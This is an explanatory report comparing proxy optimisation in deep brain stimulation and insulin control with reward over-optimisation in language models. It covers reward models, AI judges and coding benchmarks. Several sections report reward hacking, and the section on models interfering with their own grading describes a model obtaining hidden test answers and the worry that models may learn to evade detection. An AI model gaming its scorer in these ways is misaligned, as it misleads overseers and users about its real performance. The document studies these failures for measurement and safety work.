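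A safety limit also protects only against the harms it measures. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, a paper on tuning robots, explains that an earlier algorithm, SafeOpt, guaranteed that performance would never fall below a critical value. If performance means a tremor score, that guarantee does not protect against slurred speech. The tremor study avoided this problem by modelling side effects separately, but it could detect only those that patients noticed within seconds, so it would probably have missed the involuntary movements that one CLOVER-DBS patient developed after a delay.

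*Multi-objective data-driven optimization for improving deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2021) proposes a program that scores relief and side effects separately and shows the clinician the best available trade-offs. The program can discard any setting that gives less relief and more side effects than another, but the choice among the rest still depends on the patient. The evidence that more inputs lead to better settings is still indirect, because Gülke and colleagues, who broadened their score and got better results than CLOVER-DBS, tested different patients.

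#### Withheld endpoints and retesting

The tremor study shows what a withheld endpoint can reveal. During the search, patients did two simple tasks, such as holding out their arms. The examination afterwards also included drawing and, for the dominant hand, writing. Four patients had more tremor on the program's setting than on their usual one. The gap was widest in two of them, who scored 7 and 10 on the program's setting against 3 and 7 on their usual ones. Both preferred their usual settings. Sarikhani and colleagues think the gap was widest in these two because they trembled more when they wrote or drew spirals, which the search had never tested. Repeating the same two tasks might well have missed the difference.

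Retesting deals with luck, but a reliable answer for one patient takes many tests. Suppose two settings differ by one point and a single test has an error with a standard deviation of one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a clinician would need about 16 tests of each setting:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 16

Few patients could manage that in one visit. A single retest per patient is still useful, because averaging the retests across patients can show whether the search method works in general.

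#### Stopping early

Sarikhani and colleagues' search stopped after five tests in a row without an improvement of at least 0.3 points, or after 30 tests. If several settings tied for best, it chose the one with the lowest voltage. These rules save time and battery power, and they may avoid some side effects.

Stopping the search for better stimulator settings early is a weaker defence against a misleading score. It gives up some benefit when the score has only ordinary random errors, but it helps when pushing the score higher causes harm that the score leaves out, such as slurred speech. Knowing when to stop is difficult because a clinician who can't measure speech has no signal that the search has gone too far, and one who can measure it can add it to the score instead. No trial of stimulator programming covered here has compared different stopping points.

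#### What patients keep using

Patients' choices at home reflect effects that a short examination misses. In the Japanese study of settings chosen from scans, most patients who took the new settings home soon went back to their old ones, although the average motor score had not changed significantly. Use is also easy to measure, because many stimulators can store several programs and record how long each one runs.

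Some researchers now make patients' judgment the main test. In one trial listed by Syfrah (2026), patients try a standard continuous program, another continuous program and an adaptive one for a week each, and the primary outcome is the program they choose after three weeks. Another trial of adaptive stimulation on Syfrah's list uses home sensors and patients' reports to count bothersome episodes of movement or poor sleep.

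A preference is most informative when patients do not know which program is which, since they may otherwise pick the one they are used to or the one that sounds more advanced. A preference also reflects only what patients can feel. Someone might prefer a setting that slightly raises their risk of falling, because they may not fall during a three-week trial. Detecting this added risk requires counting falls in many patients over a longer time.

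## Do AI systems tuned against automated scores diverge in the same way?

Tuning a language model against an automated score can raise the score without improving the answers, much as a medical device can improve a sensor reading without helping the patient. In several experiments, the score kept rising after the answers had started to get worse. But people who judged the work have confirmed some of the gains on automated tests. AI systems can also interfere with the program that grades them, which a stimulator cannot do.

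### How developers tune a model against a score

A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then usually tune it against an automated score, which a program or another model assigns without a person judging the result.

For programming tasks, the scorer can be a test suite, which runs the model's code and checks the results. For open-ended writing, developers often use a reward model, a separate model that predicts which responses people would prefer. People first compare many pairs of responses. The reward model then learns to give each response a number r, usually by fitting this formula:

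P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, the formula predicts that people would prefer A 73% of the time. Reward models can also learn accidental patterns. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Another kind of scorer is an AI judge, a language model that grades responses by following written instructions.

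Developers use these scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to the same question and a program returns the one with the highest score. As in a search for a stimulator setting, the winning score is partly luck. In reinforcement learning, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, collects new responses and repeats. Each round starts where the last one ended, so the model can end up writing text it would almost never have produced at the start.

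Researchers can also use a score only to evaluate a finished model. If the model passes a test but its work is poor, the test doesn't fully measure quality, but tuning may not have caused the mismatch. To detect over-optimisation, researchers have to measure the model's quality separately from the score as tuning continues.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Measuring quality throughout tuning would take a huge number of human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then tuned a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

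The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. To describe this curve, the researchers needed to measure how far tuning had gone. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance, which is zero when the tuned model gives every response the same probability as the original did, and grows as the two differ. For best-of-n sampling, it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

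Choosing the best of 18 responses gives a KL distance of 1.9, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10. If d is the square root of the KL distance and R is the gold score relative to the original model, the results fit these curves:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets the early gain, and β sets how strongly further tuning reduces it. The two methods have different values of α and β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling would give these results:

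| Responses per question | KL distance | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. Best-of-n would rarely get that far, because each extra unit of KL distance takes nearly three times as many responses. Reinforcement learning can go much further from the original model. Its gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

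The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. In the search of 18 stimulator settings, independent, normally distributed errors reduced the benefit, but a longer search still helped. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its predictions were unreliable. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores remained useful for longer. A larger language model gained less from tuning but did not over-optimise more, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

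Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. In this study, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Developers can also collect fresh labels during tuning and retrain the reward model on them. The reinforcement learning formula predicts that dividing the same distance into k rounds would add β × d × ln k to the gold score if α and β stay the same in every round. The study did not test that assumption.

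The main limitation is that the gold model is also only a proxy for human preferences. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), a newer gold model matched recorded human preferences 75.2% of the time. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable because people disagree. But if the gold model and the proxy make the same error, such an experiment cannot detect the resulting harm.

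### What later studies confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods tune a language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers in place of people. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the overall pattern.

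KL distance, which measures how far a tuned model has moved from the original, has proved a poor warning sign of over-optimisation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a method that encourages varied output instead of keeping the model close to the original. One model over-optimised severely at KL distances where a smaller and a larger model did not immediately collapse. Training with a KL penalty stayed stable even when the model changed faster at each step. The penalty therefore looks more useful than it did in the 2022 results of Gao and colleagues, who warned that their finding might depend on their training settings.

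*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a family of methods that includes best-of-n sampling, the true score can change direction at most once as selection gets stricter. It can rise and then fall, or the reverse. If it rises first, developers with an independent measure of quality could check it at intervals and stop tightening selection once quality clearly declines, though noise in the measure would make the exact peak hard to find.

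#### How much tuning can the data support?

The 2022 study found that reward models trained on more comparisons led to better results, but it found no simple rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

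Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the allowed KL distance, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given question.

The limit on data arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The developer has no information about the quality of any others, so on average cannot do better than picking the best of those 2pM. The best of N normally distributed values averages at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, which gives almost the same formula.

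Tuning therefore stops helping once K exceeds what the comparisons can support, so in best-of-n sampling the number of responses should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The researchers tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters (adjustable internal values) and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and searched up to 8,192 responses per question. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and ln M explained 99.0%, so that result does not separate the two rules. The square root fitted significantly better with the larger proxies.

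Either way, the returns from more data diminish quickly. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40%. Doubling its value at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

The theory explains why gains run out but not why quality falls. The proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate from the data, and tuning against such a proxy would eventually stop improving quality but would not reduce it. Real reward models are less accurate. Aouad and colleagues also used a gold model in place of people and did not run full reinforcement learning, so the rule still needs testing under realistic conditions.

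### When useful training goes wrong

Over-optimisation also occurs when developers are trying to build something useful. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model trained to search for information and answer questions. Its score included separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format. The score and the model's accuracy rose together at first, but later the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the score stood at about 0.50.

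The developers doubled the maximum response length, but the problem returned. They concluded that the model could earn points for looking careful without being right. The Walking Performance Index, the score used in the San Francisco stimulator study, has a similar weakness, because faster walking can make up for less regular steps. The training account is inconsistent about when the two measures began to diverge, so it is better evidence that they diverged than of when they did.

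A legal-reasoning model declined much further in *Better Call Reward* (2026), where training reduced its accuracy on 320 held-out questions by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Meanwhile, its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

The decline began early. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the training score rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%. The results show no initial improvement like the one in Gao and colleagues' curves, although one may have occurred before step 15.

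### How closely do AI judges agree with people?

An AI judge can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the three authors rated how harmful 150 responses were, without knowing the judge's scores. The judge's average rank correlation with the other raters was 0.83, and a person's was 0.82. The responses came from 11 models at different stages of training, so this agreement did not depend only on untuned text. However, the raters wrote the study and used the same definitions as the judge, which probably made agreement easier.

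*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted an LLM judge's instructions until it agreed with human labels in 80% of cases on a set of 15 software projects. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. If each project had one label and the first 15 were among the 54, agreement on the other 39 was 41%. The developers had over-optimised the judge itself by choosing the instructions that worked best on a small sample.

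They also used the judge to improve another AI system's instructions automatically. The judge gave high marks to explanations containing certain keywords, so the optimising program added a standard opening full of those keywords to every explanation. This raised the score without improving the reasoning.

An automated judge whose scores have matched people's on ordinary answers may therefore still be a poor target for tuning, just as a tremor watch may be if it has been validated only in patients on ordinary treatment.

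### Code that passes tests but is not ready to use

Automated scores and human judgement are easier to compare in programming. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), 38% of the model's attempts passed tests written by the projects' developers. METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to be added to the project.

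Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. None of the four was usable, but with so few attempts the true rate of usable code could still be as high as about 60%, so the headline overstates what the study can establish. The reviewers' reasons are more informative. All four attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing them would take 26 minutes on average, compared with the 1.3 hours people had taken on the original tasks, so the unfinished code was still useful.

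A larger follow-up used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of such projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the problems, along with 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each solution. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written ones.

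Because even accepted human work often failed this review, METR divided the AI merge rates by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted rate is 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were still 24 percentage points below the automated scores. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the solutions that passed the tests. They objected to poor style, damage to other parts of the program and, in some cases, failure to fix the original problem.

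These studies show that the tests omit part of a programmer's job. They don't show that tuning made the models worse at that part, because neither study followed a model during training. The models also had only one attempt, while a human programmer could usually revise the work after a reviewer's comments.

### Tests that reject correct code

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

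The audit covered the hardest problems, so its 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole set. The 82 flawed problems it found are about 16% of the 500, still more than the 5 to 10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. METR's maintainers reviewed rejected solutions to 27 problems and found an acceptable one for only 1 of them. These findings are compatible, because a model's code can be bad even when the test it fails is unfair.

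OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, evidently because these had appeared in the models' training data. This blurs the distinction between tuning and evaluation. A model that remembers the original solution may supply a required function name that a competent programmer could not know, and so score higher because of memory rather than skill.

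In February, OpenAI recommended a newer set of coding tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, but it later withdrew the recommendation. Leading models' pass rates on the set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others let incomplete work pass. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model must pass some of the broken ones to reach 80.3%.

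OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people interpret these scores, because flawed tests make a model's failures look less serious. But the audits also cast doubt on the company's own high scores. Training on such tests could be worse than evaluating with them, because reinforcement learning would discourage correct solutions that failed and encourage incomplete ones that passed.

### When a model interferes with its own grading

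An AI system that can read files and run programs may find a way to score well without doing the task. METR calls it cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. This definition describes behaviour, so it requires no claim about what the model intended.

METR's main measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported that it could not get a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the estimate depended so heavily on how it counted cheating:

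| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found in a public model with its standard setup. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or answers. METR believes the wording of the task and instructions can affect how often this happens. The evaluation did not cover how the model acquired the behaviour, so it does not show that tuning against automated scores caused it.

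OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had itself reported incidents. It would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer problems but had learned to avoid detection.

Automated judges used to detect cheating can agree with each other and still be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave AI systems machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts and used two language models to decide which attempts had exploited them. The judges agreed on 93.6% of attempts. In 25 deliberately difficult cases with clear labels, each judge matched the human label 19 times. The judges agreed with each other in 23 of these cases, but in 5 of those 23 their shared answer differed from the human label.

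### Gains that carried over to human judgement

METR's follow-up also contains the best evidence here that better results on automated tests can reflect real improvement. Of the 95 problems, the oldest model's code passed the tests on 30 and the newest model's on 63. Across the five models, the pass rate rose by roughly 28 percentage points a year. METR estimates that adjusted merge rates rose by about 18 points a year, 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate.

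On these figures, about two-thirds of the improvement carried over to maintainers' decisions, though the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to all of it. The difference in trends also shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a very large margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

Several things changed between those models besides any tuning against tests, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tuning. It does count against the view that higher scores reflected only better test-taking, because the reviewers judged qualities that the tests did not measure, such as style. But their decisions were not independent of the tests. METR told them that the code they saw had passed, and its main analysis counted any code that failed as rejected. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the relationship may differ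 for newer models.

### How far does the comparison with medical devices hold?

AI searches involve many more attempts than medical ones, but the best score rises much more slowly than the number of attempts. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 18 averages 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 60,000 averages about 4.3. Reinforcement learning is a more important difference because it changes the distribution itself, making common the responses that were once very rare.

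Medical devices usually have firmer limits than language models tuned against automated scores. A clinician restricts a stimulator's current. Developers can limit how far tuning moves a model's output probabilities from those of the original model, measured as KL divergence, but even a small divergence can include a harmful change in behaviour. An insulin controller also aims for a set point, whereas reinforcement learning normally pushes the score as high as it can within the developers' limit.

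The second difference is that a language model with access to a computer may be able to act on its scorer, for example by looking for the file that contains the right answer. A stimulator cannot do this, although it can physically distort its own reading, as when the involuntary movements it causes raise the apparent beta power. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the tests and results where the model cannot reach them, a precaution with no real equivalent in a tremor search. That precaution wouldn't help with a judge that rewards the wrong keywords.

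Independent checks are in some respects easier for AI systems than for medical devices. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times, compare saved versions from different stages of training, and return to an earlier version if quality has fallen. Patients can't be tested this way, and the harm a trial causes them, including death, can be irreversible.

But some medical outcomes are easier to define. A death is much less open to interpretation than a maintainer's opinion of code, and maintainers rejected almost a third of the human solutions that projects had already accepted. Trials of how AI affects people's work are closer to trials with clinical endpoints. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI tools, although the best models could already solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Those tools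 are now out of date, but the trial measured their effect on programmers' speed, which a benchmark score could not have shown.

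## What happens when medical AI is trained on simulated patients or automated grades?

In one simulation, a controller trained to save money on insulin made the simulated patient's health about eight times worse on the researchers' risk score. In another simulation, a brain stimulator's controller pushed beta power well below its healthy level. Automated grades for medical language models agree fairly well with doctors' judgments, but it is unclear whether tuning a model against those grades makes it better or worse for patients.

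### A simulated insulin pump

Researchers can let a controller make dangerous mistakes on a simulated patient and record both the proxy and the true goal throughout. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used simulations to study reward hacking, in which a program scores well on the measure it is trained on but badly on the one its designers care about.

The simulated patient had type 1 diabetes, ate meals and wore a glucose sensor with noisy readings. Every five minutes, the reinforcement-learning controller received the previous four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, then chose the next dose.

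The proxy measured health risk based on the chance of dangerously low blood sugar. The true goal was to minimise the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits. The researchers had in mind a patient with little money, who might prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest.

Controllers with larger neural networks reduced the health risk further but used more insulin. The researchers assumed that insulin cost $0.32 a unit and that an emergency visit for low blood sugar cost $1,350. At those prices, treatment with the larger controllers cost more overall. One avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, so a controller that gave 10 extra units a day would have to prevent a visit about every 14 months to break even.

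In this experiment, the proxy was the patient's health, which improved while costs rose, so a patient with good insurance might call the result a success. The experiment is not evidence that optimising a glucose score harms patients. The cost calculation also left out later complications, which matter to patients and are expensive to treat.

The glucose controllers' costs rose without a sudden change in behaviour. Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, a video game and glucose control. Optimising the proxy made the true result worse in five cases, abruptly in four of them. In one traffic simulation, larger networks learned to stop a car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because cars on the motorway no longer slowed to let it in, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

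### A definition of reward hacking

Not every bad result from optimising a score is reward hacking. A controller rewarded for high glucose would harm its patient, but nobody would have considered that score a reasonable proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by comparison with a reference controller, such as one already in use. It occurs when two conditions hold:

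1. The proxy and the true goal are positively correlated in the situations that the reference controller normally produces.
2. A controller optimised for the proxy does worse on the true goal than the reference controller.

Under this definition, a new controller that is only slightly better than the old one is not an example of reward hacking, though it may be disappointing.

Whether a result counts as reward hacking can depend on the reference chosen for comparison. In CLOVER-DBS, sensor-chosen stimulator settings improved patients' movement much more than no stimulation did, but less than standard-of-care settings. This would not count as reward hacking with no stimulation as the reference, but it would with standard care as the reference if the sensor score correlates with the clinical examination under standard care.

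Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in a glucose simulation like the earlier one, but with the goals reversed. The proxy prioritised saving money on insulin, and the true goal was to minimise a standard measure of health risk. The reference controller was a neural network trained to imitate a conventional insulin controller. Cost and health were correlated under the reference controller, but that correlation broke down when the researchers trained a new controller on the proxy alone.

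### Staying close to a known controller

The researchers' remedy is to subtract a penalty from the proxy score when the new controller's behaviour moves away from the reference. They prove that this can limit the damage:

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the reference controller, in standard deviations of the scores it normally produces. The correlation between the proxy and the true goal under the reference controller is r. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two controllers behave, and is zero when they produce the same situations equally often.

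Suppose r is 0.8. If the new controller improves the proxy by 1 and χ² is 1, the true result must improve by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 0.5. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.5 but χ² to 9, the lower bound becomes (1.5 − 1.8) / 0.8, or about −0.4. The true result could now be worse than the reference, even though the proxy improved again.

Developers of language models usually limit tuning with KL distance instead. Chi-squared divergence penalises large departures more heavily. Suppose glucose is dangerously high 1% of the time under the reference controller:

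| Time with dangerously high glucose | KL distance | Chi-squared divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (same as reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 24 |

A penalty on differences in dosing may be too weak, because a controller makes 288 decisions a day and giving slightly less insulin each time can raise glucose a great deal even though no single dose looks unusual. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalised differences in how often each combination of patient state and dose occurred.

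This may also help explain why reward hacking is hard to detect. Pan and colleagues built warning systems that compared a controller's actions, step by step, with those of a trusted controller. They tested three versions on traffic and epidemic simulations, and each performed little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

These are the median health scores from five training runs of each glucose controller:

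| Controller | Health score, in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Reference | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Proxy with the best penalty on dosing differences | −73.4 |
| Proxy with the best penalty on differences in patient state and dose | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true goal | −43.4 |

With the best penalty, training on a misleading proxy gave 86% of the improvement from training on the true goal. This is encouraging because training on the same proxy without the penalty had been disastrous.

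However, the researchers used the true health score to choose the best penalty strength. They tried seven strengths of the most successful penalty, and only three produced a controller better than the reference. The weakest penalties allowed too much reward hacking. The strongest scored −113.3, which was also worse than the reference, contrary to the theory. Imperfect training is a likely reason, since the program had to estimate the divergence with a second neural network.

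Someone training a real insulin pump would also have to choose how strong to make the penalty, and would need a separate measure of patients' health to decide.

The guarantee also covers only situations that the reference controller sometimes produces, so a much better treatment that nobody has tried would fall outside it. The restriction is reasonable for a device that could kill someone, but it favours small improvements on existing care.

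Insulin pumps in everyday use are designed to keep glucose near a set point rather than to minimize the cost of insulin, so the experiment does not predict how they will behave.

### Stimulators trained on a model brain

Researchers have also trained stimulator controllers on computer models of the brain regions affected by Parkinson's disease. In *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026) tested a simple learning program called a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The program tries different options, records the reward from each and chooses the best one more and more often.

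Here the program could choose from 30 combinations of pulse rate and current, or no stimulation. The reward gave the most weight to lowering beta power and less to saving energy and leaving longer gaps between pulses. The program tried each option for one second, discarded the six with the lowest rewards and then briefly explored the rest. It almost always settled on 155 pulses per second at a low current.

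| Condition in the model | Beta power | Stimulation power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy brain | 348,000 | None |
| Parkinson's disease, no stimulation | 896,000 | None |
| Conventional stimulation | 361,000 | 492 |
| Earlier controller using a deep neural network | 336,000 | 341 |
| Bandit | 189,951 | 216 |

The bandit lowered beta power by 79% and used less than half the stimulation power of conventional treatment. If a similar setting worked in patients, it might reduce side effects and extend battery life. The bandit is also easy to override. When the researchers simulated a patient who found the chosen setting uncomfortable, the bandit dropped that setting and settled on the next best after 36 more rounds.

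The table's comparison with other methods is weaker than it looks because the figures for conventional stimulation and the neural-network controller come from an earlier paper. The bandit's results also exclude the period when it was still trying settings, some of which a patient might have found unpleasant.

A more basic problem is that beta power fell to 45% below its level in the healthy model. The researchers take any reading below the healthy level as evidence that symptoms are controlled, and their reward keeps increasing as beta power falls. But the healthy model also has beta activity, and the experiment doesn't show that removing nearly half of it is good for a patient. Rewarding closeness to the healthy level would avoid this problem.

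Conventional stimulation already brings the model's beta power to within 4% of the healthy level. Real patients improve a lot with it but do not become healthy, so healthy beta power in the model evidently doesn't mean that a patient would be healthy.

The speed of the search may not carry over to patients either. The program settles after about 39 rounds, or under two minutes, because its exploration rate falls to zero eight rounds after it has tried every option. It therefore tests most settings only once, for one second. That was enough in the model, but real recordings are noisier, and some side effects of stimulation take much longer than a second to appear.

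#### A separate measure inside the simulation

An earlier study is more informative about divergence because it judged the controller by something other than its reward. In *ε-Neural Thompson Sampling of Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Hsu, Gao and Pajic (2024) rewarded a bandit algorithm for lowering beta power while using a low pulse rate. They then measured the error index, which reflects how reliably signals pass through the model brain. The index is based on how often cells in the thalamus fail to fire exactly once within 25 milliseconds of a signal from the cortex, as every cell should in a healthy brain.

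Beta power and the error index had a correlation of 0.866 in the model, but the best controller by one measure was not always the best by the other. When Hsu and colleagues varied how much the program explored, the version with the lowest total error was not among those with the highest rewards. They attribute this partly to the imperfect correlation and partly to the reward's penalty on high pulse rates.

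They also compared their controller with constant stimulation at 90 pulses per second, which was about the controller's average rate. The controller brought beta power closer to healthy levels, but the error index was almost the same for both, a mild divergence between the two measures. Constant stimulation had already made the error index about as low as the maximum rate did, so there was little room for improvement.

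The error index is only a stand-in for how a patient moves, and surgeons cannot measure it with existing implants. Beta power also looks like a much better proxy in the model than it is in people. Its correlation of 0.866 with the error index means that it explains 75% of the variation in that index, whereas in patients it explains about 17 to 20% of the variation in motor symptoms. These are different comparisons, but the gap is large enough to expect less benefit in the clinic than in the simulation.

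Neither model includes speech, walking or mood, so neither experiment could reveal harm to them. Gupta and colleagues leave tests with real patient data for future work, though they cite a 2023 study in which researchers tried a different learned controller in patients. A useful next test would compare the bandit's setting with standard care in a blinded motor examination.

### Medical answers graded by another AI

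Doctors can check an automated grade by reading the language model's answer, without waiting years for patient outcomes. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by 262 doctors. Another language model checks whether each answer meets each criterion. Criteria carry positive or negative points, and the score is the total points earned divided by the maximum possible.

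OpenAI compared the grading model's decisions with those of doctors who judged the same answers. Their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. In five of seven subject areas, the grading model agreed with the doctors more than the average doctor did, so much of its disagreement with them reflects differences among the doctors themselves.

Agreement on each criterion does not ensure that the total is sensible. Suppose a person describes a possible heart attack, and the criteria are:

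- Tells the person to call an ambulance: +10
- Asks when the pain started: +5
- Explains other possible causes: +5
- Recommends a dangerous dose of a drug: −10

An answer that meets all four criteria scores 10 out of 20. An answer that only tells the person to call an ambulance gets the same score, though doctors would prefer it.

Some automated grades for X-ray reports count how many words a report shares with one written by a radiologist. A report with a serious error can still score well, because "There is a collapsed lung" and "There is no collapsed lung" share nearly all their words but call for opposite treatment. In 2023, Yu and colleagues asked six radiologists to count the errors in computer-generated reports on 50 chest X-rays. Common automated grades only partly matched the radiologists' judgements, and a combination of several grades matched them better.

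#### Does tuning widen the disagreement?

Tuning a model against medical criteria can raise its scores on new questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune a small language model on medical questions, with another model grading its answers against written criteria. The tuned model also scored better on HealthBench, which is a positive result because the doctors who wrote HealthBench's criteria had no part in writing the training criteria. But a language model graded the answers in both cases, so some of the improvement could come from habits that such graders reward and doctors do not.

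Tuning can widen the disagreement between automated scores and real performance. This happened with a legal-reasoning model, which became wordier and less accurate during training, and with a medical controller in the glucose simulation. Neither case shows that it happens with a language model that answers medical questions, and the HealthBench comparison cannot show it because it did not follow a model through tuning. To test this, doctors would have to judge answers from several stages of tuning without knowing which stage each came from.

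#### Are patients affected?

A study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, came closer to measuring how medical AI affects patients. It covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in 2025. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The share of patients who later said they were not feeling better did not differ significantly between the groups.

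The study suggests that a language model can help clinicians make fewer mistakes, although the model did not clearly change how patients felt. The study did not compare versions of the model with different amounts of tuning, so it does not show whether a higher automated grade leads to better care. To test that, researchers would have to give clinicians different versions and follow their patients, with safeguards in case the version with the best grade turned out to be the most dangerous.
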